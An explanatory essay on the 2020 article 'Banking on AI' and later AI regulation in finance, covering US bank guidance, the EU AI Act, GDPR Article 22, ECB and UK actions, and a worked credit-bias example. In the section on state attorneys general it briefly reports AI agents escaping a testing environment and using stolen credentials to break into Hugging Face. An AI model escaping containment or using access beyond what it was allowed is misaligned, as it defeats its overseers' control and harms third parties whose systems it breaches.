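# "Banking on AI": the case by Truby, Brown and Dahdal for binding AI rules in finance

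## What the 2020 article argues and what it asks for

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) in finance covers the duties of banks, insurers, investment firms and their supervisors when software makes or influences their decisions. By 2020 firms were using AI to score loan applicants, choose investments and look for money laundering, while governments had published many strategies and principles on AI but few binding rules. *Banking on AI* (Truby, Brown and Dahdal, 2020) argued for binding rules in finance. Jon Truby directed the Centre for Law and Development at Qatar University's College of Law, where Rafael Brown and Andrew Dahdal also taught. The Law and Financial Markets Review published the article online on 15 May 2020 with the subtitle "mandating a proactive approach to AI regulation in the financial sector".

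Truby, Brown and Dahdal argue that lawmakers should turn the international principles on AI into binding financial rules, adapted to each country's law, before AI causes serious financial harm. They believe voluntary codes leave customers and the financial system exposed, and that a crisis would provoke a reaction harsh enough to stifle useful technology too.

Truby and colleagues accept that existing financial and data protection law binds firms that use AI. But they find no significant legal duty, in any jurisdiction, to follow the principles that international bodies have written specifically for AI. A bank can therefore experiment with AI more or less freely within its existing licence. They find this odd because financial regulators usually put risk control ahead of innovation, as they did with digital currencies. They suspect the reason is either inertia or a fear of looking hostile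 to AI while countries compete to lead in it.

### The regulatory terms

An ex ante rule is a binding requirement that applies before any harm has happened, such as a duty to test a lending model for bias before using it. A right to sue over an unlawful refusal is not ex ante, because it applies only after the refusal. Truby and colleagues prefer the word "proactive" for the same idea.

Hard law is legally binding. Soft law consists of guidance or principles that authorities encourage but cannot enforce as law. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also distinguishes the two by whether government can enforce them directly. Self-regulation, where an industry writes its own standards and follows them voluntarily, is a form of soft law. The legal scholar Gary Marchant classifies it that way, along with the codes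 of conduct of professional associations, in a Carnegie Council interview, *Approches non contraignantes de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2021). Governments also write soft law, including most of the AI principles that Truby and colleagues want to make binding.

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one firm or market spreads and damages the financial system. The British regulator's definition, in the FCA Handbook, also includes serious consequences for the real economy. Truby and colleagues see data as a new channel for this risk, because firms increasingly link their data across systems and borders, so a technical fault or bad practice in one place can spread further than it once did.

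RegTech is technology, including AI, that firms use to comply with rules or that regulators use to supervise those firms. *The Use of Supervisory and Regulatory Technology by Authorities and Regulated Institutions* (2020), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, uses "RegTech" only for firms' tools and "SupTech" for authorities' tools. Truby and colleagues use "RegTech" for both, although much of their argument depends on distinguishing the two.

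### A definition and seven principles

Researchers have proposed more than seventy definitions of AI. Truby and colleagues, citing the consultancy Deloitte, adopt a working definition of AI as "a suite of autonomous self-learning and adaptively predictive technologies" that make people or firms better at performing tasks. This definition emphasizes learning, so it would exclude a credit scorecard whose weights a bank's staff set by hand. A model that learned from past loans and then stayed fixed is harder to classify, because it learned once but no longer adapts.

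The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines AI systems by what they do, which is to make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. In 2023 the OECD changed the wording to cover systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and to say that systems vary in how adaptive they are after deployment. These differences matter little in a law review article, but in a binding rule the definition would determine which of a bank's models had to comply. A definition based on self-learning would give firms a reason to describe their models as fixed.

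For their principles, Truby and colleagues look to two documents from the spring of 2019. One is the OECD recommendation, from which the G20 drew AI principles of its own that June. The other is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of an expert group that the Commission had appointed. Truby and colleagues see a consensus emerging between them and list seven principles, which the European guidelines explain roughly as follows:

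- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep proper control of the system.
- Robustness and safety: the system is accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the data are of good quality, and only people with a legitimate reason can get at them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone.
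- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with AI and get an explanation suited to them.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits all human beings, future generations included.
- Accountability: someone answers for the outcome, auditors can examine the system, and people it harms have a remedy.

This is the expert group's list almost word for word. The OECD's five principles cover much of the same ground but start from inclusive growth, and the OECD makes separate recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and retraining. The bodies behind the two documents share many member countries, so "international consensus" is a generous description of their agreement.

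Truby and colleagues also do not keep to seven principles. Their introduction names accountability, transparency, explainability and fairness, while their conclusion gives the core principles as transparency, accountability, data protection and privacy. The conclusion omits fairness, although discrimination is the first danger to clients that they examine in detail. Societal and environmental well-being is listed but not discussed. A legislature that wanted to take their advice would have to choose which version to enact.

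### What the rules would require

The more concrete demands are scattered through the article's discussion of risks. There are six:

- Fair-lending and anti-discrimination law should extend to decisions that come from AI. Truby and colleagues doubt that any firm would program bias on purpose. They worry about what a system picks up from its data.
- Investment advice should be verifiable. Someone has to be able to check the basis for a recommendation, and so judge whether the adviser avoided conflicts of interest and suited the advice to the client.
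- Firms should control and curate the data that they feed into a system, so that the data are complete, relevant and up to date.
- Clients should be told exactly what data a firm used about them. That includes "alternative data" such as social media posts, whose source a client should be able to learn and whose errors a client should be able to contest. The authors' model is the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which is meant to keep credit data accurate.
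- Firms should store data securely. A single system that holds everything about every client is convenient for the firm, but it also gives criminals a single target.
- Human beings should oversee certain decisions.

Truby and colleagues argue for some of these proposals more firmly than others. They write that regulations "should require" data quality, but say only that the need for human oversight "seems" to be the solution, and they do not list the decisions it would cover. The closest they come to a model is the European Union's existing restriction on fully automated decisions, which they call the clearest and strongest AI regulation then in force.

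Truby and colleagues do not draft a rule or name a regulator to write or enforce one. They set no threshold at which a model becomes risky enough to need checking, and they propose no penalty. They ask whether regulators should concentrate on dangers to the whole financial system or on the conduct of individual firms, but answer only that the details of both need attention.

Some of this follows from Truby and colleagues' premise that each jurisdiction should write rules to suit its own law, and an eleven-page article could hardly draft for all of them. Still, most of the difficulty lies in setting the thresholds. Data can always be more complete, so a rule needs to set how complete is enough. Verifiable advice might mean a one-line reason or a full record of how the model weighed each factor, and the cost to a firm would differ enormously. They want to avoid both a "Wild West" and over-regulation,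 but without thresholds it is hard to tell where between the two their proposals would land.

### The same rules for three uses of AI

The article's most distinctive argument is that regulation should apply "consistently and equally" to three uses of AI in finance: by firms to serve clients, by firms to comply with the law, and by regulators to supervise firms. Qatar University's summary of the article in the Gulf Times ends on this point, with a warning that rules which favour one stakeholder at the expense of others will distort the market.

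"Banking on AI" is unusual in considering supervisors' use of AI as well as firms'. Truby, Brown and Dahdal write that most discussion up to then had dealt with firms. They include supervisors partly because AI could let a regulator watch an economy's transactions in real time, and they remark that any regulator honest with themselves dreams of "absolute control". A system that learns might also revise the warning signs its human designers gave it, which would make it hard to assign fault when it went wrong. Software that scans what a firm's employees write and say to clients could leave regulators storing large samples of those employees' speech.

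Truby and colleagues argue for equal treatment by considering what would happen if lawmakers favoured one use of AI. If supervisors faced lighter rules, for instance if systems that detect money laundering could run without human oversight, they expect needless intrusion and economic waste. They imagine a financial adviser who recommends an investment in which the adviser unknowingly has a remote interest, for example through a pension fund. A powerful supervisory system finds the connection and flags it. The adviser must then answer for a conflict that played no part in the advice, and the time and energy everyone spends on the matter is a deadweight loss, a loss that benefits nobody.

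Truby and colleagues argue that leniency towards compliance software would erode a firm's culture of compliance. If a bank's system sends data to the regulator without any employee curating or even handling them, the bank may meet its obligations on paper while its staff stop feeling responsible for them. If lawmakers instead favour firms in their dealings with clients, the authors expect careless handling of personal data, discriminatory outcomes and weak cybersecurity, and think these failures could grow from one firm's problem into a systemic one.

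These are predictions, and Truby and colleagues give no case or figure to support the adviser's story. The story is also hard to reconcile with their praise elsewhere in the article for AI that reduces the number of legitimate transactions money-laundering controls wrongly flag. Whether a supervisory system wastes people's time depends heavily on how large an interest must be before the system reports it, and on whether an official reviews the flag before contacting anyone. The Financial Stability Board gave some support to the worry about compliance later in 2020, when it warned that excessive dependence on such tools could lead firms and authorities to overlook sources of risk, although it also expected automation to reduce human error.

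The reasoning also has a gap, because the predicted harms support having some rules for every use of AI, but not the same rules for every use. Each harm comes from rules that are too weak for one use, and would follow just as surely if the rules were equally weak for all three. The adviser loses the same afternoon whether or not the adviser's own firm is treated leniently. The argument about market distortion does not fill this gap, because unequal rules distort a market when they favour one competitor over another, and a supervisor does not compete with the banks it supervises.

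Applying the same rules to banks and supervisors might also work badly. A wrongly refused mortgage can change the course of someone's life, while an error in a bank's routine reporting may require only a correction. A client who distrusts one bank's software can try another bank, but a bank cannot choose another supervisor, and its supervisor can demand documents and impose fines. That power is a reason for stricter duties on supervisors in some respects, such as human review before any sanction. Other duties may need to be lighter, because an authority that had to explain every flag to the person concerned would teach money launderers how to avoid the next one.

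European lawmakers have since chosen to treat AI systems differently according to risk, although the preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 recalls the same seven principles. Under *Recital 58*, in the artificialintelligenceact.eu edition, software that assesses a person's creditworthiness is high-risk and must meet the Act's mandatory requirements, including human oversight. Systems that EU law provides for to detect financial fraud or calculate banks' capital requirements are not high-risk. The law firm William Fry, in *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, interprets the Act as ordinarily excluding anti-money-laundering systems from the high-risk class too, unless they are also meant to assess creditworthiness.

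In *Recital 59*, the lawmakers justify strict rules for law enforcement by citing the imbalance of power between authorities and individuals. But they exclude financial intelligence units, the agencies that analyse reports of suspicious transactions, when those units carry out administrative work under anti-money-laundering law. This is close to the exemption that Truby and colleagues gave as an example of favouring regulators, though other law, including data protection law, still applies to such work. We cannot yet tell from experience who was right, because the high-risk rules that cover credit scoring will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

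The best defence of Truby and colleagues is that their case requires the same principles for every use of AI in finance but allows the burdens to differ. Lenders and supervisors would both be accountable, for example, but a lender might owe an explanation to the applicant and a supervisor might owe one to a court or an auditor. Their own sources take this approach. The OECD asks those who build or use AI to apply its principles "according to their respective roles". The European expert group wanted its checklist adapted to each application, as the law blog Inside Privacy reported in *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, because a system that recommends music raises different concerns from one that proposes critical medical treatment. There is also good reason to hold supervisors to the same principles, since their AI tools can fail in the same ways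 as a bank's lending model. In the Financial Stability Board's survey, AI applications were the tools that authorities most often deployed for supervision, and the Board listed reliance on historic data and a limited ability to explain results among the possible problems.

On balance, the article supports equal principles rather than the stricter reading. Truby and colleagues want lawmakers to uniformly implement the path that the OECD and the expert group had laid out, which is a set of principles. They ask for "targeted" intervention and for human oversight of certain decisions only, and they specify no burdens that could be equal or unequal. Some of the wording does favour the stricter reading. "Consistently and equally" is hard to read any other way, and the conclusion calls for "equally applicable" frameworks and a "level AI playing field". But the claim for equal principles is easier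 to defend, and it still rules out a supervisory system whose flags no official has to answer for. It does not settle how much checking a fraud filter needs compared with a credit score.

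## Binding rules before a crisis, and what bank regulators have done

Truby and colleagues base their case for early rules mainly on what they expect to happen if lawmakers wait. They draw on the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Regulators tolerated the risks that built up before it, and afterwards imposed a large and often unpredictable increase in regulation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

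- Financial regulation is often reactive, so lawmakers tend to tighten it after a crisis.
- AI gives trouble new routes to spread, through linked data and systems.
- An AI-caused shock like that of 2008 would provoke a "knee-jerk regulatory backlash" that stifled useful AI too.
- Moderate binding rules, adopted now, would make such a shock much less likely.

Early rules would therefore protect both the public and innovation, which gives even a bank that is enthusiastic about AI a reason to want them.

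Some of what Truby and colleagues write elsewhere weakens the backlash premise. They describe the rules that followed 2008 as burdensome in compliance, cost and penalties, but they name no technology that those rules eliminated. They also say that innovations often emerge after a crisis, and they trace the growth of compliance software to the demands of the new rules. The harsh reaction to 2008 therefore helped create the market for one of the three uses of AI that they hope to protect.

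They also admit that early rules are hard to get right. A regulator who acts before any harm occurs has to guess what to examine and how closely, and strict rules would meet strong opposition. Oddly, they thought in 2020 that stringent rules, if they came, were more likely to come from cautious policymakers acting early than from a crisis. If they were right, clumsy early regulation was the more pressing danger, and their argument offers little guidance on how to avoid it.

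### The case against voluntary codes

Truby and colleagues mainly argue against voluntary governance, but their case against voluntary codes is thin and takes up only one sentence. They concede that codes "may" encourage experiments with some benefit, but write that relying on codes alone will "definitely" leave customers vulnerable and the financial system weaker. They don't name a code that failed or explain why one would.

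William Magnuson's "Artificial Financial Intelligence", published in the Harvard Business Law Review in 2020, is more specific about what could go wrong. Magnuson argues that the main danger of AI in finance is that it will make human error worse, not that it will surpass human intelligence. Models that learn from past data tend to perpetuate the status quo, and people may trust opaque results more than they should. Small mistakes can also have outsized effects on a market, because investors try to predict one another's predictions.

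If Magnuson is right about the dangers, self-regulation should work better against inaccurate models than against systemic risk. A bank that trusts a bad credit model loses its own money, so it has a reason to find the mistake, and its staff know the model better than any legislator does. An industry code could spread good practice in finding such mistakes. But a bank doesn't pay for most of the damage when its mistake spreads to other firms, so it will tend to spend too little on preventing that, even if it follows a code sincerely. The case for binding rules is therefore much stronger for systemic risk.

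In *A Sandbox Approach to Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2022), Truby, Brown, Imad Antoine Ibrahim and Oriol Caudevilla Parellada argue for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products under a regulator's supervision, usually for a limited time and with some rules relaxed. They propose sandboxes as a complement to strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault. They think strict liability alone would discourage innovation, especially by small and medium-sized firms, and they point to financial technology as a sector where sandboxes had already worked. A sandbox would also ease the calibration problem of the 2020 article, since a regulator could watch a system at work before setting a threshold. It would do less about systemic risk, because a trial of one product with a limited number of customers can't show what happens when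 hundreds of banks depend on the same model.

### How US supervisors replaced their model guidance

US bank supervision is a good test of the argument because it has long relied on soft law. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the risk of loss or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. The guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, called for banks to test their models, monitor them in use, and have people independent of the developers challenge them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal banking agency, adopted it in 2017.

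The date of SR 11-7 only partly fits the premise that regulation follows crises, since the OCC had issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997. SR 11-7 was never binding, but some banks seem to have treated it as if it were. In 2025 the OCC clarified to community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), describes principles for building, validating and governing models, which the agencies expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions with little human direction. The OCC adds that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but this is less of a change than it sounds, because the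 agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 against criticizing banks merely for departing from guidance. The exclusion of generative and agentic AI matters more. The agencies left these systems out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", which is almost exactly why Truby and colleagues wanted rules early.

The agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. In the meantime, bankers had to sort out many of the concerns about agentic AI themselves, according to an American Banker opinion column, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. A bank could still apply its existing validation practices to an AI agent, but it had no agreed account of what an examiner would expect to see.

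The OCC gave a partial answer on 4 November, in a framework for its examiners that the agency announced as the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is misleading. In AI research "superintelligence" usually means a system that far exceeds human abilities, but the OCC, following an executive order of that autumn, now uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework covers ordinary tools for lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service, and applies mostly to generative and agentic systems. Its sixteen components fall under six pillars:

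- Purpose: what the system may do.
- Risk: what would follow if its output or action were wrong.
- Control: the human review, data governance and security that could prevent a harmful action.
- Oversight: who monitors the system and who answers for it.
- Resilience: how the bank would contain a failure, recover from it and keep critical business running.
- Assurance: the tests, records and audits that show whether the controls still work.

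The OCC also offers an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. A bank may classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This improves on the April guidance, which defined models by their statistical, economic or financial methods and so excluded simple rule-based software.

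The OCC's framework includes much of what Truby and colleagues asked for, including human oversight, data quality, accountability and records that an auditor can check. But it sets no enforceable standards and no new expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). For example, a bank "may" document what an agent is for, and its controls "could" grow with the stakes. The OCC also disclosed that it had prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the content. This disclosure is a small example of the accountability that Truby and colleagues wanted from supervisors who use AI themselves.

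National banks still have examiners, who can ask questions and who supervise them under binding banking law, so the result is not self-regulation. The 2020 article's choice between hard rules and voluntary codes leaves out this middle ground, in which examiners with legal powers work from non-binding advice.

### The arguments for restraint and for more

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for restraint. In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she told a Financial Stability Board event on 7 July that controls should depend on how a bank uses AI and whether that use is material to its business or legal obligations. She wanted lighter controls for lower-risk uses and safeguards kept for higher-risk ones, and said that practices that suit a large bank with complex systems may be wrong for a small one. She also asked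 for comments on any material risks that the Board's draft report had missed. A week later, she argued that responsible innovation could lower costs and bring more products to underserved customers, according to Orrick's *Fed vice chair for supervision ties responsible AI adoption to financial inclusion* (2026).

Bowman's best point may be that the speed of change called for adaptable guidance, as she said in May, according to the ABA Banking Journal. A binding rule modelled on the 2020 article would have been written for credit scores, robo-advisers and money-laundering alerts, and might have been little use for an agent that moves money between accounts. But proportionality is an argument for graded duties, which a legislature can write into law. It could, for instance, require human approval for large automated payments and set no requirements for tools that summarize meetings. Her remarks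 are therefore a better argument for flexible rules than for unenforceable ones.

In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to regulate the AI industry at once, warning of a threat to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. They first cited a July incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), the group wants federal oversight of safety testing, government-led responses to incidents with public findings, and no federal override of state AI laws. It also wants international cooperation to prevent "harmful superintelligence".

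Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, argues against self-regulation more directly than Truby and colleagues do. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he complains that the companies building AI are "largely policing themselves". *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, an American Banker report (Pape, 2026), contrasts the letter to Congress with the actions of the banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

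The contrast is fair, but the two sides are talking about different companies. The attorneys general want duties for AI developers, which have no equivalent of a resident bank examiner with legal powers. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that a developer can lose control of its own agents, but much weaker evidence that a supervised bank would. It matters for banks mainly because they buy from these developers, but the 2020 article covers financial firms and their regulators and proposes no duties for suppliers.

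### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Central Bank (ECB) could make firmer demands. On 7 July 2026, the day of Bowman's speech, Claudia Buch, chair of its Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), Buch warned that new AI models can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them at unprecedented speed, leaving banks less time to repair the flaws. Each bank had until 31 October to submit an action plan with measures, resources, responsibilities and timelines, though the repairs themselves could take longer. The ECB also postponed its annual technology-risk questionnaire from September to February so that banks could concentrate on the work.

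The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), calls the letter a material escalation of the ECB's expectations. Buch based it on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a binding EU regulation of December 2022 on how financial firms manage their technology. The EU adopted DORA without waiting for a cyberattack to bring down its banks, so financial regulation doesn't always follow a crisis. DORA is also the best evidence here for making rules in advance, because it gave the ECB a legal basis to act when a new threat appeared. But DORA covers technology in general, and its usefulness in 2026 suggests that binding rules on resilience can handle some AI risks without a special law on AI. That is a different remedy from turning AI principles into hard law.

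In the United Kingdom, the dispute was over whether regulators were doing enough with existing rules. The House of Commons Treasury Committee opened an inquiry in February 2025 and reported on 20 January 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025). FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis* reports that more than three-quarters of UK financial firms were using AI by then. The committee accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach and asked for stress tests built around AI-driven market shocks. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* reports that it also asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to spell out, before the end of 2026, what the rules that protect consumers require of firms using AI. The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud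 providers as critical third parties, which would bring them under direct oversight.

Parliament published the replies of the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA on 16 April (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She pointed to the Bank's 2023 principles on model risk, which apply to any technology but take account of AI. She agreed that stress testing was valuable and described work on scenarios, including simulations of whether AI trading agents might all move the same way and deepen a market fall. On critical third parties, she reported only that the Treasury was gathering evidence and had designated none.

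Most of the activities Breeden lists (surveys, roundtables, a consortium with industry) are ways of learning about AI. They go beyond waiting but add no new protection, so the committee's complaint is partly justified. Breeden also cites the industry's approval of the Bank's flexible approach, which is weak evidence because firms seldom object to light regulation. The delay over AI and cloud suppliers is harder to defend. A single bank can't do much about the whole sector's dependence on one provider, so only a public authority is well placed to manage that risk.

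### Cyberattacks and the spread of risk

By October 2026, officials' worries about stability centred on cyberattacks and autonomous agents. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cite six people familiar with regulators' efforts to contain the risks, some of whom feared that attacks on banks or rogue agents could undermine global financial stability. Despite the narrow scope of the April guidance, US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems and whether they used Chinese-developed technology. European supervisors were pressing for better recovery plans. An executive at a large European bank feared major damage within six months.

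These are mostly anonymous accounts of what people fear, though some attacks had already happened. Anand and colleagues report that the security company CrowdStrike linked a hack on South Korean banks to a person in China who had probably used two AI tools. The OCC had warned in May that AI was making attacks on banks faster and easier to mount, while also giving banks better defences, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026).

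Truby and colleagues warned that one firm's weak cybersecurity could become a systemic problem, and thought the danger greater where firms had no guidance on fitting AI into their security. In July 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, issued a formal warning about systemic cyber risk from the most advanced AI models. A likely route is through software that many banks share, where one flaw could set off a chain of failures (TechCentral.ie, 2026). The premise that linked systems give problems new ways to spread now has wide official support.

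Truby and colleagues, however, mostly had in mind a bank's own AI and the client data that feed it, while the ECB describes a danger from attackers who use AI. A bank that used no AI would still be exposed, and a duty to make lending models fair and explainable wouldn't help. Faster repair of flaws, tested backups and suppliers that can keep up do help, and Buch asked for all three under DORA.

### Whether a shock has tested the backlash premise

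AI has not yet caused a financial shock on the scale of 2008, so nobody knows whether one would bring the reaction that Truby and colleagues predict. In April 2026 Breeden wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, though the risk might grow quickly. She also mentioned that software shares had fallen earlier in the year, after investors began to worry that AI would disrupt those companies. The 2020 article describes a different kind of shock, one that would start with AI systems inside finance, and the rules it proposes would not have affected software share prices.

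The claim that moderate early rules would prevent a shock is also untested. The US agencies have set no binding AI-specific rules for banks, the Bank of England relies on principles that apply to any technology, and the EU AI Act's main duties for credit scoring don't apply yet.

The Hugging Face break-in led 26 attorneys general to demand immediate legislation, which fits the backlash premise. Yet six weeks after their letter, the OCC issued a framework with no enforceable standards and declared its support for the "reasonable adoption" of AI. The break-in closed no bank and cost no depositor any savings, so it is a poor guide to what Congress would do after an incident that did.

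## Lending and insurance decisions: bias and automated refusals

A biased lending model can do harm for years without causing a financial shock, and the bank may not notice. The bank sees which borrowers default but never learns which refused applicants would have repaid, so its losses give it little reason to look for unfair refusals.

Truby and colleagues give the example of an AI system that finds a link between address and loan default. Because of where they live, the system may then refuse people who could have repaid, denying them credit that might have helped them improve their circumstances. The result can be unjust even when the statistics are accurate, since an applicant who would repay may live in an area where defaults are more common. Past prejudice may also have distorted the data, as when police discrimination leads to more arrests in an ethnic community and a model treats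 the arrests as a neutral fact.

Proxy discrimination is unequal treatment of a protected group through a factor that correlates with membership, such as a postcode. The address example is strictly about class, and most anti-discrimination law doesn't prohibit discrimination against poor people. It becomes proxy discrimination if the poorer area is also where, for example, most of a city's Black residents live.

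### A worked example

In an invented example, Anna and Ben each have a 4% risk of default, but Ben lives in an area where more people default. A model gives equal weight to the person's own risk and the area's average, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 6%.

| Applicant | Own risk | Area average | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4% | 4% | 4% | Approved |
| Ben | 4% | 10% | 7% | Refused |

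If the 10% is accurate, the data contain nothing to correct. But if a previous lender had recorded late payments in Ben's area as defaults, and the true average was 6%, Ben would score 5% with the corrected data and get his loan. The data quality that Truby and colleagues demand would therefore help Ben only if the existing data were wrong.

A real bank has to estimate Ben's own risk, and his address may tell it something useful, for instance that the area depends on one struggling employer. Using the address could then improve the bank's predictions on average and still be wrong about Ben. Four kinds of rule would affect his case differently:

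- **A ban on using race** changes nothing, because the model has no information about race. A ban on using addresses would help, unless the model could work out the area from other data, such as where Ben shops.
- **A test of unequal outcomes** compares groups. Suppose 100 minority and 100 majority applicants all have a 4% risk, and 60 of the minority but only 20 of the majority live in Ben's area. The bank refuses 60% of one group and 20% of the other, and would have to justify the weight it gives to area. If it cut that weight to a quarter, Ben would score 5.5% and all 200 would get loans.
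- **A right to an explanation** tells Ben that his area added three points to his score. If the bank has an old address for him, he can correct it. If the address is right, he knows why he has no loan.
- **Human review** lets a loan officer see Ben's good record and approve him, provided that the officer has the authority to overrule the model and is willing to use it. If Ben is the only one of the 80 refused applicants who asks, the other 79 stay refused.

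Only the test of unequal outcomes puts direct pressure on the bank to change the model for everyone.

Insurance is a harder case because insurers routinely set prices by group risk. Truby and colleagues imagine a life insurer that denies cover to someone because people of the same ethnicity are more prone to an illness. A ban on using ethnicity would prevent this, but it would not stop a model that inferred ethnicity from surnames. They concede that regulators would have to impose "politically motivated value judgements" on such systems. Courts had already imposed such judgements on insurers in cases that did not involve AI. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics supported the difference.

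### Article 22 and the credit-scoring cases

Truby and colleagues admired Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) most among existing laws. The article, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

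Article 22 has three exceptions, any one of which allows a firm to automate such a decision: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Truby and colleagues quote the list correctly but later summarize it as though a firm had to meet all three conditions.

Truby, Brown and Dahdal also overstate Article 22 when they write that it allows no "human-absent system" to make credit decisions. A bank can refuse a loan automatically if it has the applicant's valid explicit consent. It must then let the applicant ask for human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision, under a paragraph of Article 22 that the paper doesn't quote. For many applicants, Article 22 is therefore closer to a right of appeal than to a guarantee that a person will decide.

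The Court of Justice strengthened the GDPR's protection against automated decisions in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the agency could avoid responsibility because it hadn't refused the loan, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

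If a credit agency had given Ben his 7%, and a bank's staff nearly always refused anyone above 6%, the agency would now need one of the three exceptions. The ruling leaves unclear how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that people in this position can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. A bank could, for example, tell Ben that he would have got the loan if his area's average had been 8% or lower. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or data protection authority,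 which then decides how much the customer may see.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of permitted automated decisions. The new wording would clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would help lenders that want to automate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law from the same package of proposals, amended the AI Act and the EU's regulations on aviation safety and machinery but did not change the GDPR.

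### What applicants can see and correct

Alternative data can help lenders judge people who have no credit history. Truby and colleagues mention social media posts, public records and online purchase histories. Shops share purchase histories with the customer's permission, usually given through a dense licence agreement. Such data may help someone without a credit history get a first loan, but that person has little else on file to outweigh a mistake.

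US law lets people dispute errors in their credit reports, and the GDPR gives people in the EU a right to see and correct their personal data. These rights are much less useful when the data is accurate but means very little. If a model has learned that people who post online late at night default more often, an applicant can't dispute the time of a post that was recorded correctly.

The EU has gone further on consumer loans than "Banking on AI" proposed. A 2023 directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, bars lenders from treating social networks as an external source when they check creditworthiness. It also allows consumers to ask for human intervention when the check involves automated processing.

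### The EU AI Act's duties and their new date

The AI Act comes closest to the ex ante rules that Truby and colleagues wanted. Its list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring and systems that assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The list doesn't cover car insurance or models that score companies.

Most of the work falls on the provider, the firm that develops a system or sells it under its own name. A provider must:

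- manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use;
- use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- design the system so that people can oversee it, and give lenders instructions for its use;
- make the system suitably accurate and secure, and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market.

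For credit and insurance, the provider makes that last assessment itself, with no outside body involved. A bank that builds its own model has the provider's duties as well as the lender's.

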